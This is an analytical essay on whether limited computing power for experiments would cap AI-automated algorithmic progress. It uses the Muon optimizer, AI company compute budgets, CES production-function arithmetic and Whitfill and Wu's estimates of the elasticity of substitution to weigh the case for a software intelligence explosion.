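# Compute limits on experiments and AI-automated algorithmic progress

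## What are experiments for in AI research, and why might they hold back automated researchers?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power ("compute"), or more capability with the same compute. It is one of the two main sources of AI progress. The other is growth in compute, which developers achieve by buying more and better chips. Human researchers have produced most algorithmic progress so far, but AI systems are doing a growing share of the work, and the leading companies aim to automate it.

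Researchers generally find out whether a new method works by training models with it, which takes chips. Whether automating AI research would make progress much faster therefore depends partly on how much a limited supply of chips would hold back these experiments. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen if the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

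*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. Its simplest measure uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. An earlier estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, cited in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), put the doubling time at eight months for 2012 to 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months.

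Both figures cover only part of what researchers improve. Eth and Davidson also count better data, better fine-tuning, and better "scaffolding", the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in several steps. Some of these advances let a model do things that earlier models did not do at all, and a measure based on an old capability does not capture them.

### One improvement, from idea to final run

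Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and six colleagues published in 2024, shows why algorithmic improvements need experiments. An optimizer is the rule that determines how to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) after each batch of training text. For nearly a decade, most developers used an optimizer called AdamW. Like AdamW, Muon keeps a running average of recent adjustments, known as the momentum. It then treats the momentum for each layer of the model as a matrix and orthogonalizes it, which evens out the adjustment so that a few directions do not dominate. Coming up with this idea takes no compute, but the mathematics does not guarantee that a model will learn faster, so researchers have to train models to find out.

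The first tests of Muon were small. Jordan's group developed it in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A blog post by varunneal quotes Jordan as saying "I only trust speedruns," because he sees no relationship between how good a paper about an optimizer looks and whether the optimizer works. Runs of this size are cheap. Muon's PyPI page lists a 1.35-fold improvement in the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2, and a model that matched the largest GPT-2 for $175 of compute. The project's GitHub repository includes a comparison of Muon with AdamW and two other optimizers on a 124-million-parameter model, and a claim that Muon gets over 30% more out of each training example.

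A frontier model can be thousands of times larger than that, and many ideas that help a small model do little for a big one. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, made two changes to scale Muon up. It added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and was already used in AdamW, and it adjusted the size of the update for each parameter. It then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).

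*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites 2025 results that put Muon's compute efficiency at twice AdamW's. In the experiments in *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025), Muon reached any given level of performance with 48 to 52% of the computation AdamW needed. On those figures, Muon alone doubled algorithmic efficiency for the training it applies to. But the small and large comparisons used different set-ups, so they do not show how the benefit changes with size.

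Developers then used Muon in final runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers used it for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Moonshot used it to train a model with one trillion parameters. *Dion3* (2026) attributes that success partly to luck, because the software of the time happened to store the optimizer's data in a way that suited Muon, and Moonshot's design kept most of the matrices small. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a new problem in which the raw scores a model uses to weigh one token against another grew under Muon. The developers had to clip these scores and monitor them without slowing the run.

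### Where the computing power goes

Muon's developers and adopters used compute in different ways, and the distinctions matter to the dispute. Training compute, in the narrow sense, goes into the final run that produces the model a company releases. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, which includes small trials, comparisons between settings, and runs that fail. Inference compute goes into running trained models, both to answer customers' questions and to power the AI systems that write code and plan experiments inside the company. An automated researcher therefore needs inference compute to run and experimental compute to test its ideas.

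Outsiders can only estimate how a company divides its chips. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2025) puts final training runs at about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute that year. The other 90% went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. Press reports based on documents for investors gave $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute and a total of $5 billion. It estimated the cost of the final training runs separately, at about $500 million in all. For GPT-4.5, it combined ranges for the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) and the length of the run (90 to 165 days) with a rental price per chip-hour. The $5 billion total excludes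 the $1.8 billion that OpenAI spent on inference.

The estimate relies on projections for the last months of 2024 and on that guess about the accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite it alongside two other sets of figures that make it more believable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) has the most direct data, because it counts the hours that chips spent on OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

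| Developer or model | Period | Research and development compute | Share in final training runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| OLMo 3 | Whole project, without synthetic data | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% | Morrison and colleagues |

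The company figures measure spending rather than computation performed. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail or researchers stop to find a fault, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. The 90% also includes work that doesn't test ideas, such as generating training data.

Development work took 68.5% of the chip-hours in OLMo 3's pretraining. This work covers searches for good settings, trials of data mixtures, failed runs, and "ablations", in which researchers remove one component to see what it contributed. In the post-training stages, which turn the raw model into an assistant or a reasoning model, development took over 91%. Morrison and colleagues attribute the high total to the number of stages, each with its own settings and design choices. An earlier project that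 consisted mainly of pretraining spent only about half its compute on development.

These budgets show that developers found experiments worth paying for while their stock of chips was growing quickly, but the same developers might find substitutes for experiments if chips ran short.

The division has probably changed since 2024, too. In a comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5, Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. In its introduction to the AI Chip Users explorer, a data set on who uses AI chips, Epoch AI gives a commitment of about $50 billion for all of OpenAI's compute in 2026, which it says is roughly triple the 2025 budget. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote that statement, found no published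 figure for the share itself.

### How many AI researchers could one company run?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in AI research. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. A company can use these improvements to run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips, once each copy needs less compute, or to train a more capable researcher with the compute it already has. If the loop made progress accelerate without additional hardware, the result would be what Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion.

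In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues estimate the size of such a workforce. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count that many tokens as one researcher's working day. OpenAI's compute could therefore support the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The tokens per researcher-day could be off by about ten times in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

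The calculation assumes that expert-level AI researchers would need about as much compute to run as today's systems. That could easily be wrong. If they needed ten times the compute for a day's work, the central estimate would drop to 2 million. The calculation also assigns all of OpenAI's inference capacity to research, leaving none for customers. Still, even a workforce of 1 million would be hundreds of times larger than the present one, so the conclusion that thinking would become abundant holds even if the estimate is much too high.

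Automated researchers' experiments may use more compute than the researchers themselves. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, the leading company uses 5 to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

### Ideas, tests and a fixed stock of chips

The objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the workforce grows and the number of chips does not, each researcher gets a smaller share, and most of them have to wait to run their experiments.

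OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development outside final training runs. Divided among 20 million automated researchers, that is roughly $225 each for the year, slightly more than the $175 it cost to match the largest GPT-2. OpenAI has much more compute now, so the true figure would be higher, but even ten times as much would not buy each researcher an experiment anywhere near the size of Moonlight.

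Automated researchers could need fewer chips if they chose their experiments better. With plenty of time to think, they could discard weak ideas before running them and get more information from each run. Eth and Davidson add that algorithmic progress reduces the compute experiments need, since a method that halves the compute for training a model of a certain capability also halves it for an experiment that trains one. They consider the limit on experiments a major obstacle but think there are plausible ways around it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this limit mixed.

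Muon's history gives some support to both sides. Its inventors found it with runs that used little compute, and according to varunneal, competitors testing refinements to it have since helped cut the speedrun record from 45 minutes to about 2.2, which is a lot of progress for so little compute. But the changes that made Muon suitable for large models came as researchers scaled it up, and the developers of Motif 3 still had to control scores when they used it in a full training run. Much of the disagreement is about whether cleverer researchers could have foreseen those problems from small runs.

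While companies keep buying chips, it is hard to tell from the pace of progress which view is right, because both imply that extra chips would speed up research. The views differ in what they imply for a compute freeze, in which the total stock of AI chips stays constant while the number or quality of AI researchers rises. Eth and Davidson consider such a case, holding hardware constant from the moment AI systems can do all AI research, although they expect that it would actually keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues also hold compute fixed in their baseline model.

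Under a freeze, a company can still choose how to use its chips. It can move them from final training runs to experiments, or from serving customers to running AI researchers, and better algorithms will get more out of every chip. But a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time, so adding researchers uses chips that could have run experiments.

If the objection is right, a freeze would bring an early gain as companies put their chips to better use, and then very little more, however many researchers they added. If the reply is right, progress would keep rising with the workforce. Scarce chips could also slow research without ever capping it. Economists describe these possibilities by the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are research labor (the thinking and coding that people or AI systems do) and experimental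 compute, which together produce research effort. Diminishing returns would slow progress even with unlimited chips, because each further improvement takes more research effort as researchers use up the easier discoveries.

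## How much faster would research go if researchers multiplied and compute stayed fixed?

Both sides of the dispute usually model a compute freeze with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs into one output. Given a value for the elasticity of substitution, σ, the formula predicts how much research effort would rise for any increase in the workforce. The prediction also depends on compute's weight in research, which has received less attention than σ but can matter as much.

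### The formula and its ceiling

For AI research, the formula is

R = [aE^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research effort, E is experimental compute and L is research labor. To simplify the arithmetic, each is measured as a multiple of its present amount, so all three equal 1 today. The compute weight, a, lies between 0 and 1. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, a equals the share of that budget that currently goes to experimental compute. The exponent ρ is another way to express σ, and is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ is 1, and positive when σ is above 1.

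*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the same formula and shows how σ affects a company's mix of compute and researchers. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. The ratio rises by 0.5% if σ = 0.5, because compute is a poor substitute for researchers, and by 2% if σ = 2.

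Suppose that experimental compute stays at 1, the workforce grows from 1 to 1,000, a is 0.5, and ρ is −0.4, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.71. Raising 1,000 to the power −0.4 gives 0.063, so the labor term shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.03, while the compute term stays at 0.5. The sum is 0.53, and raising it to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives 4.9. A thousand times as many researchers would therefore produce only about five times as much research effort.

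Adding still more researchers would hardly help. When ρ is negative, the labor term shrinks toward zero as labor grows, leaving only the compute term, so R approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ) times E. In this example the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Every value of σ below 1 produces a ceiling, but it gets higher as σ approaches 1.

At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so economists use its limit, R = E^a × L^(1−a), known as the Cobb-Douglas function. With a = 0.5, research effort grows with the square root of the workforce, without a ceiling. The table shows research effort as a multiple of today's for different values of σ, with E fixed and a = 0.5.

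| σ | ρ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Labor × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | large and negative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | none |

The value 2.58 is the higher of two conflicting estimates that Whitfill and Wu obtained from company data. Leaving aside the extreme case in the first row, a tenfold larger workforce gives between 2.4 and 4.6 times the effort. These results would be hard to tell apart in practice, so a company could expand its research staff considerably without learning which row applies. With a thousandfold larger workforce, the results range from 5 to 330 times the effort.

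The speed of algorithmic progress may also rise less than proportionally with research effort, R. Whitfill and Wu raise R to a power λ of at most 1 to allow for losses from doing more research in parallel. If λ were 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort would make progress less than six times faster. Most of the arguments over the ceiling use λ = 1, so that R is the speed of progress, which is the assumption most favorable to rapid acceleration.

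### Epoch AI's comparison with manufacturing

In early 2025, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* made an influential argument for a low ceiling. Epoch AI had previously estimated that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. It now argued that research also needs data from experiments. Among the areas of software it had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as Epoch AI acknowledged, it doesn't show how far researchers could replace them.

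Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing. It concluded that with a value this low, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

With a = 0.5 and σ at exactly 0.7, the formula caps the speed of research at about five times the recent pace, but it doesn't cap total progress. At that pace, algorithmic efficiency would improve tenfold in about six months. Progress would fizzle out sooner only if new ideas also became harder to find, at a rate fast enough to slow research down again.

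In a second comparison, Epoch AI noted that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without dramatically accelerating science. It acknowledged that this is little direct evidence about labor and experiments. It also called all of this evidence low in quality and allowed that σ for AI research might be 1 or more, but it thought a software-only explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

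The manufacturing figure for σ may not apply to AI research. Factory workers can't make the product without machines, but AI researchers use experiments to get information, which they can sometimes get in other ways, such as by reanalyzing old results or running a smaller test. This suggests that σ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing. It doesn't establish how much higher, which matters because the answers in the table change greatly between σ = 0.7 and σ = 1.

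### Is the ceiling implausibly low?

Tom Davidson replied to Epoch AI in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025). Forethought, a research organization that studies how society might handle very advanced AI, published the reply as a rough research note. Davidson had been told that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 when a = 0.5. He gave several reasons for thinking that ρ is closer to zero in AI research than most of these estimates.

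One good reason to distrust the ceiling of 5 or 6 is that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by only about a factor of two. In a software intelligence explosion, labor would grow by several factors of ten while compute stayed the same. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and Davidson thinks economists favor it more for its theoretical convenience than for its fit to the data. This objection doesn't imply that the ceiling is higher, and it applies equally to any forecast that uses the same formula with a ρ nearer to zero.

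He also points out that estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher. Cobb-Douglas, with σ = 1, describes long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because, when labor suddenly becomes abundant, firms cannot use much of it with their existing methods, but over time they invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks AI researchers could do the same for AI research, and that they think so fast that the adjustment could take days or weeks rather than decades.

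How fast that adjustment would happen is less certain. Some new ways of working, such as better planning or more careful analysis, would take only thought, but others would need testing. For example, to learn which small experiments predict the results of large ones, researchers have to run some of the large ones, and faster thinking does not make those runs finish sooner.

Davidson mentions an extreme case, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers replace an experiment by doing the neural network's calculations in their heads. He uses it only to show that no strict ceiling can exist in principle. If compute were frozen, this wouldn't help even in principle, because the AI researchers themselves run on chips and would use far more computation than the experiment they replaced.

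Another difference is that factory data record the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey, then still unpublished, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median. Their median answer was sixfold. If a better researcher is equivalent to several ordinary ones, the ceiling stays the same, because it holds for any amount of labor. But if better researchers get more information from each experiment, that is like having more experimental compute. The ceiling is proportional to E, so making every experiment twice as informative would double the ceiling.

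Davidson gives more weight to an argument about the ceiling on the speed-up. With ρ = −0.4, the formula implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers working on today's chips could speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold. He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts even ceilings below 30. With a = 0.5, those ceilings correspond to ρ of −0.3 and −0.2, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

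Davidson infers the range for ρ from his judgment about the ceiling, so the range is not separate evidence that the ceiling is high. He bases that judgment on conversations with AI researchers and on the many things abundant labor could do, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. He accepts that a skeptic could say the ceiling is low.

Some researchers inside AI companies seem to hold something like the skeptic's view. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply labor by 900. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog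 of experiments waiting for compute.

The researchers' overall estimates ranged from about 2 to 20 times faster progress. The first expected progress to go 1.5 to 3 times faster, depending on the period, and the second expected about 3.3 times faster. The third thought 60 years of progress would take three years, a 20-fold speed-up. The fourth expected three years of progress to go 10 times faster, but ten years of progress only about 3 times faster. The fifth expected three years of progress to go 3 times faster and ten years of progress 5 to 10 times faster.

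In the CES formula with a = 0.5, a 2-fold speed-up from 900 times the labor corresponds to a ρ of about −1, and a 20-fold speed-up to about −0.07. These two values span nearly the whole disputed range of ρ. With a ceiling of 10, the lowest Davidson considers plausible, 900 times the labor would give a speed-up of about 6.7. The first two researchers' estimates were well below that.

These numbers are not direct estimates for a compute freeze. The interviewers assumed extra compute to run the AI copies and let the company's other compute keep growing at its usual rate, so a true freeze would probably give smaller speed-ups. On the other hand, the researchers were estimating AI progress as a whole, including the part that comes from buying more chips, which extra researchers would not speed up in this scenario. If that part were half of progress, a threefold speed-up overall would mean a fivefold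 speed-up in algorithms. The copies were also no smarter than the people they replaced, whereas Davidson had superintelligent researchers in mind. And five people, chosen through Forethought's own contacts, cannot settle the question. Still, their answers show that some informed people expect a low ceiling, so it cannot be ruled out just because it seems implausible.

Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, meaning a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. He expected compute to be a weak constraint at first and a strong one later. He argued that if ρ is between −0.2 and 0, its exact value makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. This somewhat understates the effect of ρ, since with a thousandfold increase in labor, the formula already gives a 10-fold research speedup for ρ = −0.2 and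 a 32-fold speedup for ρ = 0.

### Where do today's companies sit on the curve?

An objection on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, concerns the starting point. In its example, a world has as much compute as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical AI company employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Applied to Bob's world, the same formula, with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about five or six times faster than Bob. That would be absurd, since ordinary AI companies already make progress far more than six times faster than Bob would.

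The mistake is to assume equal weights in Bob's world. If a is 0.5 in our world and Bob supplies one ten-thousandth of our research labor, the formula puts his research effort at about 1/1,900 of ours and compute's weight in his world at only about 2.5%. The weight is low because he has far more compute than he can use, and almost all the benefit would come from more labor. With that weight, the ceiling is about 10,000 times Bob's pace, which is the same absolute level as 5.7 times ours. The formula is consistent, but it is useful only if one knows how scarce labor and compute are at the starting point.

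Davidson's response was that AI companies clearly want more of both. They pay top researchers very high salaries, and their researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be close to useless at the margin. This makes equal weights a reasonable first guess. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* is more skeptical, arguing that compute for experiments limits AI companies and the number of researchers does not. If that were literally true, a would be close to 1 and the ceiling would be close to today's pace, but companies would then have little reason to compete so hard for researchers.

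Compute's share of spending gives a rough estimate of the weight. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 10/17, or about 0.59. With that weight, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to about 3.8 for σ = 0.71, and from 32 to about 14 for σ = 0.83.

The true share could be quite different. Epoch AI's broader figure of about $4.5 billion, which covers all compute outside final training runs, would raise compute's share to 87% and lower the two ceilings to about 1.4 and 2.1. That share is probably too high, because not all of that compute goes to experiments and employing researchers costs more than their salaries. A fast-growing company may also not be spending efficiently. Davidson treats a as less important than ρ and fixes it at 0.5, but on these figures a plausible change in a can matter as much as the difference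 between σ = 0.71 and σ = 0.83.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, develop Bob's case by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has only a week and 800 employees, none of them better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class researchers and 50 years, which represents AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to match SlowCorp's total progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects at least another tenfold speed-up, with a best guess of about 20-fold.

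Someone who thinks the ceiling is low can accept the first guess and reject the second, because when σ is below 1, losing labor slows research much more than gaining labor speeds it up. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, cutting the workforce to a thousandth slows research about 200-fold, while multiplying it by a thousand speeds research up only about fivefold. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat field, where 100 times less water would ruin the harvest but 100 times more would barely improve it.

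They answer that AI research has already been through a change of this kind. The compute available for research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when AlexNet (an influential early image-recognition network) appeared, and 2025. If labor and compute could be in balance only within a narrow range, the field should have left that range long ago.

If research labor grew a thousandfold over the same period, compute per unit of labor grew at least 10,000-fold. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights today, compute's weight at the time of AlexNet would then have been about 98%, and additional researchers would have added almost nothing. That value of ρ also implies that companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper, but they have spent enormous sums on it. Davidson found this argument persuasive and took it as further reason to put ρ above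 −0.2 in the simple version of the formula.

A skeptic can avoid the problem by changing what E measures. If researchers need frontier experiments, each a substantial fraction of the size of the largest current training run, then E is the number of those experiments a company can run. That number has changed much less than total compute because training runs have also grown. The history of the field is therefore strong evidence against a low σ between labor and raw compute, but much weaker evidence against a low σ between labor and frontier experiments.

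### Sharing fixed chips between researchers and experiments

The examples so far added researchers without taking any chips from experiments. An AI company whose total compute is frozen could not do that for long. Whitfill and Wu write the research workforce as the number of human researchers plus A × K/c, where A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute each AI researcher needs before any further gains in efficiency. They hold K and experimental compute each fixed, but a company could move chips between the two.

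To find the best split, suppose that all the chips in question run experiments today, and that together they could run N times the present workforce instead. If the company gives a share s of the chips to AI researchers, then E is 1 − s and L is s × N, ignoring the human staff. At σ = 1, research effort is

R = (1 − s)^a × (sN)^(1−a)

As the company moves chips from experiments to AI researchers, the extra labor raises the logarithm of R at the rate (1 − a)/s, and the lost experiments lower it at the rate a/(1 − s). These rates are equal when s = 1 − a, so the company should keep a fraction a of its chips for experiments and run AI researchers on the rest. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives the same rule for a person who divides time between two tasks. The best split doesn't depend on N, so it stays the same even if better algorithms let each chip run many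 more researchers.

With a = 0.5 and N = 2,000, half the chips would run a workforce 1,000 times the present one, and the other half would run experiments. Research effort would rise about 22-fold, compared with 32-fold if the same workforce used no chips. An N of 2,000 is small compared with Chan and colleagues' central estimate for OpenAI.

The company would not have to get the split exactly right. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its compute to run AI researchers. If it used the rest for experiments, effort in this example would still rise about 18-fold. The leading company in the AI 2027 scenario gives experiments more compute relative to AI researchers. At σ = 1, that split would be best if a were between about 0.78 and 0.88.

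For other values of σ, the best split does depend on N. Cunningham's general formula gives these results for N = 2,000 and a = 0.5:

| σ | Best share of chips for experiments | Research effort compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 90% | 3.9 |
| 0.83 | 78% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 22 |
| 2.58 | under 0.001% | about 650 |

When σ is below 1, experiments are the scarce input, and the company should keep most of its chips on them. As better algorithms reduce the compute each AI researcher needs, the company should move more chips back to experiments, until experiments use almost all the chips and research effort approaches the same ceiling as before. Research effort could exceed that ceiling only if experiments needed less compute or became more informative.

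At σ = 2.58, the formula implies that the company should stop running experiments almost entirely. It also implies that today's researchers, with no experimental compute, would make about a third as much progress as they do now. That is hard to believe, because researchers could not tell whether Muon worked until they had trained models with it. A σ this high might describe small changes in the mix of labor and compute, but it cannot hold all the way down to zero experiments, so the 330-fold and 650-fold speed-ups are not realistic predictions for a compute freeze.

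## What do measurements say about swapping researchers for compute?

In August 2025, Whitfill and Wu published the first attempt to measure σ at leading AI companies. From the same data, they estimated σ at 2.58 using one definition of the compute input and at −0.10 using another. The lower estimate would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. Their data are not enough to determine which definition is right.

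### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Outsiders can't observe research effort, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what companies buy. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and σ determines how far a company that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers in response. In logarithms, the rule is

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + σ ln(a/(1 − a))

Here w is a researcher's wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The last term is constant, so σ is the slope of ln(E/L) against ln(w/p).

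The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the listed periods add up to 25 company-years. Both regressions remove constant differences between the companies, so their estimates of σ depend on how each company changed over time.

Because researchers may need larger experiments as models grow, Whitfill and Wu also try a version that replaces E with the number of frontier experiments a company can run:

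n = x × (E/T)

T is the compute that goes into training the company's models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't change n, because they make experiments and final runs more efficient by the same factor. The cost-minimizing choice is now

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

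The only change to the regression is that it also controls for training compute. The table gives the results, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
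| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments. In a compute freeze, a thousand times as many researchers would add nothing unless they found ways to learn more from small runs, which would raise x. In Whitfill and Wu's growth model, a software intelligence explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below.

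The standard errors are probably too small, because the usual methods are unreliable with only four companies. When Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in their data, the standard errors for the main results rose to 0.66 and 0.42. The estimate for raw compute from 2020 onward is also much less certain. It is 1.49, which is within one standard error of 1.

### Why one added control reverses the answer

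An imaginary company shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose that over ten years its research compute and training compute both grow 10,000-fold, its staff grows 25-fold, and compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. Compute per researcher has risen 400-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is log 400 / log 10, or about 2.6. (I chose these numbers to come out near the real estimate.)

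We can instead count frontier experiments. Each one takes 10,000 times as much compute, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 1,000 times as much relative to a researcher's wage. The company can still run the same number of them, but it has 25 times as many researchers, so experiments per researcher have fallen 25-fold. σ is therefore log 25 / log 1,000, or about 0.47.

In both calculations, the company's spending on compute has grown 40-fold relative to its wage bill. If the input is raw compute, the company is spending a growing share of its budget on it even as it gets cheaper, which suggests that compute is a good substitute for researchers. If the input is frontier experiments, the company is spending a growing share on them as they get more expensive, which suggests that researchers are a poor substitute for them. Whitfill and Wu explain their results in much the same way.

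If compute's share of spending rises while compute gets cheaper and frontier experiments get more expensive, the two estimates in a simple comparison like this must fall on opposite sides of 1. More years of data showing the same trends would therefore not settle the question.

The estimate for frontier experiments is even lower than 0.47, which may be partly due to how Whitfill and Wu constructed the data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments is then always x/3, and ln(E/L) equals ln T − ln L minus a constant. Once the regression controls for ln T, the only variation left is in the number of staff.

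The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies did not have noticeably fewer staff when wages were high relative to the price of compute. This is weak evidence about experiments, because the number of experiments never varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

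Random errors in the wage and price figures add to the problem by pulling the estimate of σ toward zero, whatever its true value. Controlling for training compute makes this bias worse. Training compute and the ratio of wages to compute prices both rose over the period, so the control leaves less real variation in the ratio, and errors make up more of what remains.

Adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate of σ, but this is weak evidence for the frontier version. The argument is that the estimate should not change if the raw-compute formula is right. However, research compute in these data is training compute divided by three, so anything that raises a company's measured research compute for reasons other than prices also raises its training compute. Controlling for training compute would absorb that variation and could change the estimate even if raw compute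 were the right input.

### How far could bad data move the estimates?

The ratio of one third comes from the press reports on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate that 90% of that year's compute went to work outside final training runs implies a ratio of about nine to one. Denain and Wu's figures imply about seven to one for Z.ai and three to one for MiniMax. Much of what is listed as training in OpenAI's accounts was probably experimental.

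If the ratio were wrong by the same factor in every year, only the constant would be affected, and neither estimate would change. Both would change if the ratio had shifted over time. In the example, if research compute had risen tenfold relative to training compute over the decade, σ would be 3.6 for raw compute and 0.13 for frontier experiments. If it had fallen tenfold, the values would be 1.6 and 0.80.

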